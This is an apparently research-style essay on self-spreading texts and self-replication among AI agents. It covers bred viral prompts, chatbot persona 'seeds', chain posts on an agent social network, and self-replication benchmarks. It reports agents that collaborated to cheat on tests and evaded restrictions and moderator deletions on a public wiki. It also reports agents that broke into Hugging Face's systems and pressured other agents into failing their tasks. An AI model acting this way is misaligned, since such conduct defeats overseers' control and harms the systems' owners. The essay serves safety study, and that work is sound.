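- crediting the text to a named agent, which made it look more legitimate;
- adding a growing list of the agents that had passed it on;
- replacing a command to act immediately with a conditional suggestion;
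- explaining why each agent should make its own choice to continue.

Some copies of the cryptocurrency text even encouraged later agents to revise it.

The agents, not Kimi K2.5, made these changes. Later copies inherited them, and a version continued only if it infected another agent. The higher infection rates suggest that some of the changes helped the instructions spread more, as natural selection requires.

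The evidence is still thin. With 50 meetings, an infection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best of several versions may look better than the original by luck. A version can also become common by chance with only 20 meetings at each hop. Repeating the run several times and testing each change separately would show whether the same kinds of change consistently help the instructions spread.

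### From a planted text to an unplanned one

The 20-hop runs produced unplanned changes to designed texts, much as accidents in Word produced new versions of macro viruses. The runs show that a self-propagating text can survive in a population of agents and can probably adapt to it, but not that such a text would emerge without help. For the bred texts, the researchers supplied the starting point, a model that rewrote the text to help it spread, and a score that favored versions that spread.

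That help seems to have mattered a great deal. A full breeding run tried more than a hundred texts, all written to spread, and still failed for some goals. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that carriers stopped passing a text on unless its request to do so was both explicit and central. Ordinary requests to tell others are usually made in passing.

However, we can't infer from the number of attempts how rare self-propagating texts are. The researchers wanted each text to carry a particular ideology or get agents to do something they might well refuse. An unplanned text could have any content, including something useful that agents had no reason to resist. Some ideologies dissolved while their carriers kept recruiting, so the original message wasn't always necessary.

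The chain could test fairly directly whether such requests arise unplanned. Researchers could start it with agents that had ordinary work notes and no planted text, let them interact and save text freely, and look for any request that agents were still passing on after several context wipes. They could then give that request to clean agents to check whether the request itself caused the copying. To estimate how often such texts arise, they would have to run many chains and include the ones that produced none in the count.

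## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

In 2025, texts that seemed to spread themselves appeared on Reddit, and no researcher had deliberately produced them. Chatbots wrote most of them during long conversations, and people posted them for others to paste into their own chatbots. Lopez (2025) described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the online forum LessWrong.

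The texts were about personas, which are characters that a model plays consistently, usually with a name and a distinctive voice. Lopez calls these "Spiral Personas" because they talk so much about spirals, along with recursion, consciousness and their own awakening.

### From a conversation to a post and back

In a typical case, a user who has been talking to ChatGPT a lot, usually to GPT-4o, announces that it has "awakened". The user introduces the persona on Reddit with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot soon writes most of the user's posts. The user and chatbot then start a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a collection of "seeds" and "spores".

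A seed is a prompt meant to call up this kind of persona in someone else's chatbot. A spore records the details of a particular persona so that the persona can continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Most spores are for personal use, so seeds are the better candidates for replicators. A seed completes a cycle of replication when someone pastes it into a chatbot and the resulting persona writes a new seed that the user posts. Pasting copies a seed exactly, but the new persona may write a very different one, in which case little more than the general idea passes down.

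*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of inheritance. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the company's safeguards. The user pasted the message into several conversations and revised it between them, so later copies inherited the changes. But the same person made all the copies.

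Chatbots and users designed these seed texts to call up personas and tested whether they worked. But nobody planned for ordinary conversations to lead so many people to make and share them.

### What a search of Reddit can show

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, and recorded 115 cases. She guessed that the true number was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. By her figures, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so even 20,000 cases would be about one in 9,500 daily users.

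Lopez's search could find only people who posted, so it missed anyone who kept a persona private. It probably missed most people who pasted a seed and got an ordinary reply, since they had little reason to mention it. Lopez also lists things that seemed to make people susceptible, including heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether these were more common among the people she found than among other Reddit users.

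We can't calculate R for seeds without the missing numbers. Suppose 1,000 people read a seed and 1% of them paste it into a chatbot, though nobody seems to know the real percentage. If the seed works half the time, roughly as Lopez found when she tried a few on ChatGPT 5, that makes five new personas. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says that about 30% of personas led to a project. If every project included posting a seed, R would be 1.5 and the seeds could keep spreading. If only 0.5% of readers pasted the seed, R would be 0.75 and the seeds would die out.

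Chat logs show more than posts do, but the available logs come from an unusual group. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Such claims were much more common in longer conversations, perhaps because the claims kept users talking, or because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

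### Who or what is doing the spreading?

There are several explanations for the pattern, and more than one could be right.

Lopez thinks most of the spreading is probably not deliberate, but she takes seriously the possibility that some personas pursue it deliberately. Such personas should suggest posting even to users who have shown no interest in it, and change tactics when one fails. Lopez thought many of the projects were out of character for the users. She also found two personas that had switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read. But a model playing a secretive, newly conscious AI would probably write this way too, since such characters are common in science fiction. Complete chat logs would be better evidence, because they could show who first suggested posting.

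Natural selection could favour texts that spread well even if no human or AI intends them to spread. *Persona Parasitology*, a reply to Lopez, argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom. A sincerely friendly persona could therefore be part of a pattern that harms its users. The reply predicts that variants will specialise. Those that rely on a long relationship with one user should become less harmful, because they depend on the user staying well. Those that spread by getting manifestos into training data can do more harm, because the user only has to upload the text. Features that help a text spread, such as a desire for continuity, should last, while decorative ones, such as spirals, should drift.

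According to the reply, personas that still look much the same in late 2026 will be evidence against strong selection. Nobody seems to have published a comparison yet. Selection also requires lineages, and Lopez reports no case in which one user's seed reached a second user, whose chatbot then wrote a seed that reached a third. One commenter doubted that the pattern had completed even one reproductive cycle.

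Users may also have their own reasons to spread the texts. In a comment on Lopez's post, a writer called nostalgebraist compared the post to an account of Christianity that treats the Bible as an infectious text and never mentions what Christians believe. People who think their chatbot is a conscious being in distress will naturally want to help it. On this view, the same text would not spread among people who read it as fiction, and users who stopped believing would stop posting. Lopez reports that users often recovered after the chatbot told them too blatant a lie. She also found that personas hostile to spirals seemed to mirror their users.

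Lopez replied that a pattern can be parasitic even if its hosts mean well, and that the chatbots had given users an inflated sense of their own importance. Other commenters thought the users already had that sense before they used the chatbots. Either way, users' beliefs don't rule out selection. Chain letters also depend on what their readers believe, and some wordings persuade more readers than others.

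Finally, these personas may be attractors. In that case, they should appear when a model changes, even among people who have never seen a seed, and become rarer when the model is withdrawn. The timing fits fairly well. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, days after an update to the model. Cases became less common in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though the company brought it back within days. Some users were upset to find that other people had posted "their" insights, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied them. But the timing would also fit a spreading text if the update made GPT-4o more receptive to seeds.

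The themes appeared before the seeds did. John David Pressman, another commenter, quoted similar writing about self-awareness by the model LLaMA 2, which he had posted in September 2023. Users' beliefs could also arise independently, without a seed or any contact between users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that tends to agree with its user can make even a perfectly rational person confident of something false.

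Seeds may work partly by triggering an attractor, meaning behaviour that the model was already prone to. One commenter compared them to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already misfold in that way. Lopez's trial on ChatGPT 5 doesn't show whether seeds work like this, since many seeds describe the persona they are meant to produce, and the model may have followed the description. A better test would put an arbitrary invented word in a seed and check whether the word appears in seeds that the new personas write.

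### Why the texts sound alike

Two seeds that both talk about resonance and consciousness might have a common ancestor, or models might write that way whenever they are asked for a text that spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed the same style in the texts they had bred to spread between agents, so they checked where it came from. They had a language model write ten new texts for each ideology and action in their study, with no selection. They repeated this with instructions reworded to be less suggestive, for example by leaving out explicit mentions of context wipes. The table shows how many of the texts contained each theme.

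| Theme | New texts, original instructions | New texts, reworded instructions | Bred texts that spread well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Protocols | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| Made-up technical claims | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

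Most themes were about as common before selection as after it, which suggests that they came mainly from the tendencies of the model that wrote the texts. Talk of convergence was rarer in the successful texts. The figures for consciousness are harder to interpret. The original instructions evidently encouraged the theme, and at 96% before selection it could hardly become more common. The category also includes persistence, which is hard to avoid in a text about surviving a context wipe.

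Other models had similar habits, with Llama 3.3 a notable exception. So similarity between seeds on Reddit is weak evidence that one came from another. However, these newer models may have learned the style from the Reddit posts, some of which were meant to end up in training data. Llama 3.3 fits this idea, since it came out in December 2024, before the wave of posts. But it is only one model, and Pressman's example comes from LLaMA 2, which is older still.

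### Whether the themes help a text spread

A theme can come from the writer's habits and still help a text spread. To test for this, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite their texts without the themes. In the team of coding agents, the rewritten texts spread noticeably less well, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting itself may have caused some of this drop, because versions rewritten around two of the themes also did worse than the originals, though usually by less.

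In the chain of agents that met in pairs, removing the themes usually made the ideological texts spread less well too, but the one promoting American dominance spread better without them. The texts that called for a specific action spread about as well overall without the themes, although the cryptocurrency advertisement spread much less well among Gemini 3 Flash agents and the text about an installation script spread much better among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. The researchers also bred new ideological texts under instructions to avoid the themes, and some of these spread well.

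These results varied a lot between runs, and the themes were hard to remove completely. Removing them could also make a text's purpose more obvious. One original text used vague language about "governance capacity" to imply that China was superior, while the rewritten version stated directly that China had the best model of governance. Agents may have rejected the plainer version because its purpose was clear. Papadopoulos and colleagues similarly suggest that the themes make harmful ideas more acceptable by presenting them less plainly.

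They also looked for a more direct effect inside two models, Gemma and Qwen. They compared each model's internal activity under themed instructions with its activity under plain instructions to hold and spread the same belief, and used the average difference as a direction representing the themes. In both models, this direction was close to the ones for mystical characters such as "oracle" and "echo", and far from the one for "student".

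The researchers then gave each model a passion, such as a love of books, and a tool for messaging another agent, and asked what it wanted to do. When they pushed the model's activity along the themed direction, a technique called steering, it contacted the other agent substantially more often. But the themed instructions may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the belief. If so, the direction captured those appeals along with the style, and the extra messages might have had nothing to do with resonance or consciousness. The test also didn't measure whether steering the model would make the recipient more likely to adopt the belief or pass it on.

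If the effect is real, it could help explain the Reddit personas without assuming they have goals. A chatbot that had started using mystical language might become more likely to suggest sharing its messages, just because models associate that language with spreading ideas.

### Do newer models still produce these personas?

GPT-5 seems less likely than GPT-4o to claim to be conscious. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of both models, one person who rated the conversations wrote that GPT-4o claimed consciousness and told the user to "stay with me". Another wrote that GPT-5 avoided such claims and calmed the user's more delusional impulses. These are individual remarks, so they don't show how often either model behaved this way.

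Newer models can still take on the style. Seeds often worked when Lopez tried them on ChatGPT 5, and models in the 2026 study used the same themes when asked to write texts that spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues let six agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, post freely on a private imitation of Moltbook. Their posts drifted towards consciousness, continuity and "digital souls", but the agents could read one another's posts, so they may not have arrived at these subjects independently.

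Nobody seems to have repeated Lopez's Reddit search for these newer models. If people are still sharing seeds and getting personas from models that rarely produce them unprompted, copying probably matters a great deal. If the personas largely disappeared with GPT-4o, that model was probably the main cause, unless companies have since trained their models to resist seeds.

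## What has spread among agents on open networks

People had to carry the seeds on Reddit from one chatbot to the next. In 2026, large numbers of agents began reading one another's writing directly, on a social network built for them, on public wikis and on a server inside OpenAI. In all three places, agents wrote or did similar things. They may have copied one another in a chain, each agent picking it up from the one before. But they may also have read the same original, or have been instances of one model that had the same task and came up with the same idea separately.

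### Posts and reposts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened on 28 January 2026. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and by 31 January they were writing nearly 43,000 posts a day. One dataset covering 23 days contains 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments by 47,241 agents, or about eight posts and 59 comments per agent. Yee and Koh's three-week archive has almost twice as many agents, so the measured size of the network depends on which accounts one counts.

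The agents on Moltbook wrote a lot about themselves and their own nature, as several models do when they talk to copies of themselves. Many replies were formulaic, and conversations quickly lost coherence as the chain of replies grew. This makes it hard for a text to survive several retellings there.

It is also hard to tell how much the agents did on their own initiative. Four accounts, apparently working together, wrote 32% of all the comments in one dataset. But people's influence on a conversation faded fast, with an estimated half-life of 0.65 replies, which leaves about a third of it after one reply and 4% after three. People could therefore start a lot of activity without controlling where it went. But if agents passed on so little of what people contributed, they probably passed on little from other agents either.

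Yee and Koh counted a phrase as a spreading "cascade" whenever at least two agents had used the same sequence of two to five words, and they treated the earliest post as the source. They found 10,323 cascades with a total of 8.6 million adoptions. The whole archive has only about 2.7 million interactions, so there were more than three adoptions per interaction. This suggests that many of the phrases were ordinary English that agents would have used anyway. They classed only 317 cascades as concerning skills and six as concerning behaviour.

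Yee and Koh also tested whether seeing a phrase made agents more likely to use it. In one statistical model, the probability of adoption rose with each exposure, but by less each time. In another, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. They interpret both results as diminishing returns, but the second may also have arisen because agents that had seen a phrase many times without using it were the least inclined to use it. Neither model can show that exposure caused adoption, because an agent that reads a lot about a subject is also likely to write about it.

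Papadopoulos and colleagues searched more directly for texts that asked agents to spread them. They started with 1.4 million posts from before mid-March and removed every post that mentioned the token mbc-20, the subject of a long spam campaign, which left 0.7 million. A keyword filter picked out about 35,000 posts with language such as requests to repost, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged about 2,000 of these to be attempts to spread something like a mind virus. About 400 authors wrote them. There were probably far fewer than 2,000 different texts, since the main posters repeated themselves.

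The researchers then looked for other posts with the same links, the same ten-word sequences or a similar meaning. In most of the resulting clusters, one or a few agents had written nearly all the posts, and new posts stopped appearing soon after those agents stopped posting.

The most prominent example promoted a Moltbook community called m/askmoltys. Like a chain letter, the text contained instructions for spreading it: agents were to post in the community, add the whole invitation to all their future posts and save this rule in their memory. Seven accounts wrote the great majority of the posts. They posted at equal rates, and one person probably controlled them all. Some other agents followed the instructions, but there was no sign that the text spread from them to anyone else. On the researchers' simulated Moltbook, too, text sometimes spread to other agents but not onward from them.

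Crustafarianism, an invented religion about shedding one's shell, spread slightly better. It had a website and an installer that replaced an agent's identity file. One agent wrote most of the posts, and others kept posting briefly after it slowed down, but fewer than ten of the posts with the installation instruction came from other agents. The religion was also popular with people online, so some agents may have joined because of their owners.

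This search could miss a text that agents saved and acted on without posting about it, or one that spread without containing a request to spread it. Removing the mbc-20 posts made sense, but it took out half of the data, so the search would have missed any agents that took up the token because they had read about it. The result is fairly clear for texts that did contain an open request. Agents posted about 2,000 such requests on a busy network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found none that clearly kept spreading without its original posters, so R was evidently below 1 for these texts.

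### Shared answers on a German wiki

Agents on Moltbook had little to gain from what other agents wrote, but agents on a German wiki that spring had a lot to gain. OpenAI had given agents difficult research questions to answer within a time limit. The agents could read the web but weren't supposed to write to it. Some found public wikis, running on software more than 20 years old, that they could edit anyway.

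Four independent researchers, led by Sydney Von Arx, discovered the agents' posts and published them in September. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates:

- **11 May:** Agents tried out test edits.
- **24 May:** They began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for software developers.
- **2 June:** A moderator noticed and cleaned up what looked like spam.
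- **16 June:** Activity surged, with about 13,000 edits over the next week.
- **19 June:** Agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ".
- **22 June:** Activity stopped, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down.
- **1–2 July:** There was one last burst of edits, on a different topic.

The researchers counted roughly 18,000 posts, while Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, according to tbreak. The news report *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* says the agents gave themselves 3,700 different names, or about one name for every five posts. The number of agents may differ from the number of names, because one agent could use several names and two agents could choose the same one.

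Nobody had told the agents to collaborate, but much of what they posted on the wiki was answers, which other agents could use to save time for the next question. Agents also described ways around OpenAI's restrictions for others to try. According to *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an article from the consultancy noze, they built tools to measure when they were being shut down and left instructions for later agents.

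Findings passed from one agent to another, but most of them probably didn't replicate. The wiki stored each answer exactly and could show it to any number of readers, who had no reason to post it again while the page was still there.

The moderator's deletions gave agents a reason to copy whole pages, and one agent posted a notice telling readers which backup to try if the page vanished. If later agents had copied the backups and kept the "ZZZ" prefix because pages with it lasted longer, natural selection would have been acting on the page names. But activity stopped three days after the first backups, so there was little time for this to happen. Even if it had, the prefix would have started as a deliberate choice by agents who understood the deletions, rather than as a random change that happened to survive.

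It is harder to explain how so many agents came to use the same wiki. Noze suggests that the wiki was a focal point, a choice that people who can't communicate make because each expects the others to make it. For instance, two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the main clock. Instances of one model should be especially good at coordinating this way because they tend to think of the same things.

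The way Von Arx and her colleagues found the wiki supports this idea. They asked Kimi K3, a model from a different company, to name old sites that agents could write to despite such restrictions. The software behind DSEWiki was the second wiki program on its list, so OpenAI's agents could have thought of it without a message from anyone. But this doesn't explain why the agents settled on one dormant German site.

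Willison suggests another possibility. OpenAI was training these agents, so if the ones that used the wiki gave better answers, training may have made later agents more likely to go there from the start. The habit would then have spread through the model's weights rather than through text. He presents this as a guess and says he would like OpenAI to confirm it.

The agents' answers could be a better test of copying than their choice of wiki. Two agents may both find the right answer independently, but they are much less likely to make the same strange mistake. If one agent posted such a mistake and others then submitted it, the others almost certainly copied it. Checking this would require the answers that the agents submitted to OpenAI as well as their posts on the wiki.

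The attribution to OpenAI is firm for the German wiki because the company has acknowledged the case. The agents also identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone could have typed that. The attribution is much weaker for other sites. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry class's wiki. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts. Much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers usually can't tell which company was running the agents.

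### A message board inside OpenAI

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after organising the attack on a message board of their own. Fortune (2026) compares this board to the German wiki, because agents used both to trade ways of cheating on a test. It also reports that researchers believe the agents behind the later wiki finds were a different group, because those agents had permission to use the web, while the attackers had to break out.

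Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They reconstructed events from the board's contents and about 1,300 agents' transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. There was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warn that some errors probably remain.

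On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent was supposed to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight in the test. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and many searched a server that supplied software packages to all the agents. One that called itself PHASEONE10841 found that it could leave messages there and posted a request for help with its task.

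Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents often expressed excitement at finding the board. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" in its reasoning.

The board couldn't send anything to an agent that hadn't found it. New agents arrived mainly because they were stuck and searched the same server, and their numbers jumped when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. Although the growth resembles an epidemic, calculating a reproduction number (R) from the number of participants would be misleading. The board may have become easier to notice as it filled up, but that is a weaker effect than one agent infecting the next.

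The idea of starting a board also kept arising without being copied, as an attractor does. Agents had left each other messages on the same server in June, but OpenAI erased them all on 6 July by replacing the server with a blank one. Two days later agents set up a new board, and about five hours after that PHASEONE10841 started the main one without knowing about the other. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have reportedly done so too. Training may have strengthened the habit, as Willison suggests for the wiki, but the investigation did not cover how it arose.

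### How the attack gained participants

About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found it. This agent had a much larger budget left, so PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The successor, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big], directed hundreds of agents. It wrote about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents it chose often assigned parts of their work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big].

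Requests could therefore travel more than one hop, but they changed along the way. Each coordinator split its assignment into different jobs, so coordinators passed on a shared aim more than a specific text.

A false belief also lasted for days. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they thought the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. The agents had got the idea from a published paper about the test, and any of them could have read it and made the same mistake independently. So although PHASEONE10841 told its successor about the imagined check, the mistake may not have been inherited the way the misspelling in Hintze's genomes was.

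This belief led to the attack, since the agents hoped Hugging Face's systems would contain information about how the scoring worked. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had login credentials for the site. The next morning, an agent called 38148c posted some. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and a third put out an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work. Participation among established members of the board then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and roughly 700 agents took part in total.

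Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have more than one reason for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring software or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
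| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack served a goal they already had, and only a quarter because another agent had assigned them a role. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. Near-identical agents with the same problem would be likely to react in the same way to the same news, so many could join quickly without having to tell one another about the attack.

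A shared model and task can't fully explain the agents' behavior, though, because without the board, hundreds of them would not have switched to the same target within hours of one agent's discovery. Some messages persuaded agents to give up their own chance of success. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their tasks. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but agreed after others urged it to. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so these agents may have treated requests from strangers as instructions.

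Recruitment in which recruits go on to recruit others is closer to replication than the rush to join the attack. But Wijk and colleagues describe the volunteers running experiments, not recruiting others, and many of them ended their own runs in the process. Agents also didn't always go along with the group. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it.

We can't tell how long the attack would have continued. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all 11 main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

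### Conventions that agents copied

How the agents used the board is better evidence of copying than the attack is. Almost every message began with "zz", which put it at the top of the list because the tool that agents used to read the server sorted its contents in reverse alphabetical order. Wijk and colleagues think PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an unrelated item it saw, called "zzhacked".

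The example messages from the earlier board don't have the prefix, although agents running on the same models wrote them during the same tests, so these models don't seem to always add it. The prefix also affected whether a message was read. The server held about 20 million entries, and only 1.2 million of them began with "zz", so a message without the prefix would have been very hard to find. The pattern could therefore be inherited, and it affected its own success.

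However, the earlier board worked differently, so a prefix may have been no use there. Some agents on the main board may also have worked out for themselves why "zz" helped. The similar "ZZZ" pages on the German wiki show how easily this can happen. Agents there wanted their pages to come last in a list of deletions, whereas agents on the board wanted their messages to come first in a list of files. Alphabetical order explains both prefixes without one group having copied the other.

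A shared board also makes it hard to count hops between agents. The thousandth agent could read PHASEONE10841's first message as easily as the second could. If it used "zz", it might have learned the prefix from that message or from any of the thousands written since.

Wijk and colleagues could follow the spread of personal mailboxes more closely because they had the agents' reasoning. On the evening of 9 July, an agent made a folder for messages addressed to it, with "MAILBOX" in the name, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first attempt. It called its folder an "INBOX" and asked others to put their replies there. Within minutes it tried to write to another agent's inbox and found that there wasn't one. That agent wrote to it several hours later and eventually made an inbox too.

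Around eight hours after the second agent's attempt, another agent created an inbox with an underscore between "INBOX" and its own name. Seven minutes later, a different agent looked inside, decided to follow "this new convention" and made one for itself, also with an underscore. That folder eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest case in which the investigators could show that an agent had copied the idea rather than reinvented it. By the end of 13 July, 19,504 messages had gone through mailboxes.

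Mailboxes nearly meet the definition of a replicator. One led to another, at least one copy kept a small detail of the original, and agents copied the idea because it worked. No one at OpenAI asked for mailboxes, and the agents that invented them did so to receive messages, not to spread a convention. A mailbox didn't need to contain an instruction to make more mailboxes, because it was useful to whoever made one. But the clearest evidence covers only one instance of copying, and the idea arose independently at least twice. Small differences in the mailboxes' names might allow someone to trace longer chains of copying, if enough agents kept those differences.

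Another convention, signing messages cryptographically, outlasted many of the agents that first used it. Agents began signing messages on 13 July to prove who had written them, after one agent accidentally posted in another's name. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent adopted the practice after seeing another's signature. A different agent apparently trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

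A later group of agents rediscovered the board, took up signing from the first group, and sent many more signed messages than the first group had. They had not taken part in the discussion that led to signing, so they must have relied largely on what was still written on the board. This is the best evidence in the three cases that a practice passed to new agents through text alone. But Wijk and colleagues did not trace which agents had learned it from which, because it happened after the period they investigated ended on 13 July.

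## Replicating programs written or run by AI agents

Agents copied one another's mailboxes because the mailboxes were useful. An agent might write or start a self-copying program for the same reason, for example to keep a service running or to protect its work from a program that keeps deleting it. A capable model can write such a program directly, without relying on chance.

Most of the evidence comes from tests in which people told agents to replicate. These tests show what agents can do, but not how often they would replicate during ordinary work. In a few tests, people gave agents only a task and let them choose the method.

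### Agents with instructions to replicate

If anyone can download a model's weights, an agent running on that model may be able to copy itself by using ordinary file commands to copy the weights and supporting software, then starting a second instance. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group led by Xudong Pan showed in 2024 and 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could do this from start to finish.

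Pan's group said its 2024 result crossed a "red line", a term several international statements on AI safety apply to self-replication. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, accepts that the agents copied their weights and software to another file system and changed their approach after errors, but points out that the agents didn't meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation.

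RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that Black, Stickland and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests four abilities that an AI model would need to spread: obtaining resources, getting hold of its weights, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. The five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but they succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

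Newer models succeed more often. Live in the Future, a website, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts to break into a remote computer, install an AI model there and hand it the task of replicating. The agents had explicit instructions, and the targets had deliberate weaknesses. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights of Opus 4.6, so the installed model was presumably a different one.

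Hintze tested whether 34 models could write a replicator from a description. The prompt explained how his system would run a genome, which is the code that trains the next model, and asked for one that worked. Five of nine flagship models and two of seven open-weight models wrote genomes whose offspring also replicated. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that he ran locally did. Anthropic's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written Hintze's other genomes while working as his coding agent.

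### A large model and eight emulated devices

For a report dated 12 October 2026, Anthropic studied whether AI models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, testing parts of the process separately. Tom's Hardware describes the tests in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. In one, the small model Qwen3.5-9B set up the software for running an AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, researchers linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, to run a single model. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

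The spreading test used eight emulated Android devices that the researchers deliberately left open to outside commands. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, directed an agent that moved from one device to the next and set up an AI model on each. The agent reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

However, GLM-5.2 installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. No other open-weight model in the test could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's direction. This was closer to spam than to a chain letter, since turning off that one server would apparently have stopped the spread.

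Press reports differ on how much the small models could do. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* states that they can already replicate themselves. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, reports that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could complete the individual steps but struggled with the whole sequence. Gupta's version fits the more detailed account in Tom's Hardware.

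Gupta also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, which made the test easier than breaking into a well-defended computer, though many household devices are not well defended. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) describes Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. Anthropic based its estimates of spread on Kimwolf and acknowledged that they were rough because they relied on one type of device and one past case.

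An AI worm would have to send several gigabytes to each new device, which defenders could notice, and Anthropic expects each copy to take days. The worm's reproduction number (R) also depends on how long each device stays infected, so slow copying doesn't necessarily make R low. If a copy took three days and a device stayed infected for 15, that device could infect up to five others. It would infect none if its owner restarted it every night and restarting erased the model.

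Anthropic forecast that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings were unsurprising but that nobody had independently verified them. He considered people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat than AI systems acting alone.

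An agent could replicate without copying the model it runs on. TechRadar describes another scenario from Anthropic's report, in which an agent uses stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI service. Each copy would need only the agent's software, its instructions and a way to reach the service. This would make it far smaller than a copy of the model, but the company running the service could cut it off.

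### When copying is part of the job

Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether agents would replicate without being told to. They gave the agents tasks on Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across a group of machines. They concluded that more than half of 21 models had a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication, but their definition and prompts make this finding less alarming than it sounds.

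They define self-replication as an agent deploying a complete replica of itself, including its weights, software and settings, on other machines without human supervision. Agents that used closed models such as Claude and GPT-4o didn't meet this definition, because their replicas contained no weights and contacted the same company-hosted model as the original. In the first job, an agent counted as replicating if it told Kubernetes, which did the copying, to run more copies of the agent's own service.

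The prompt for this job told the agent that it was handling requests from outside and had to take "appropriate measures" if its load became unhealthy. The prompt didn't mention copies, but engineers routinely add copies of a busy service, and the agent had to replicate until it reached at least three copies to complete the task.

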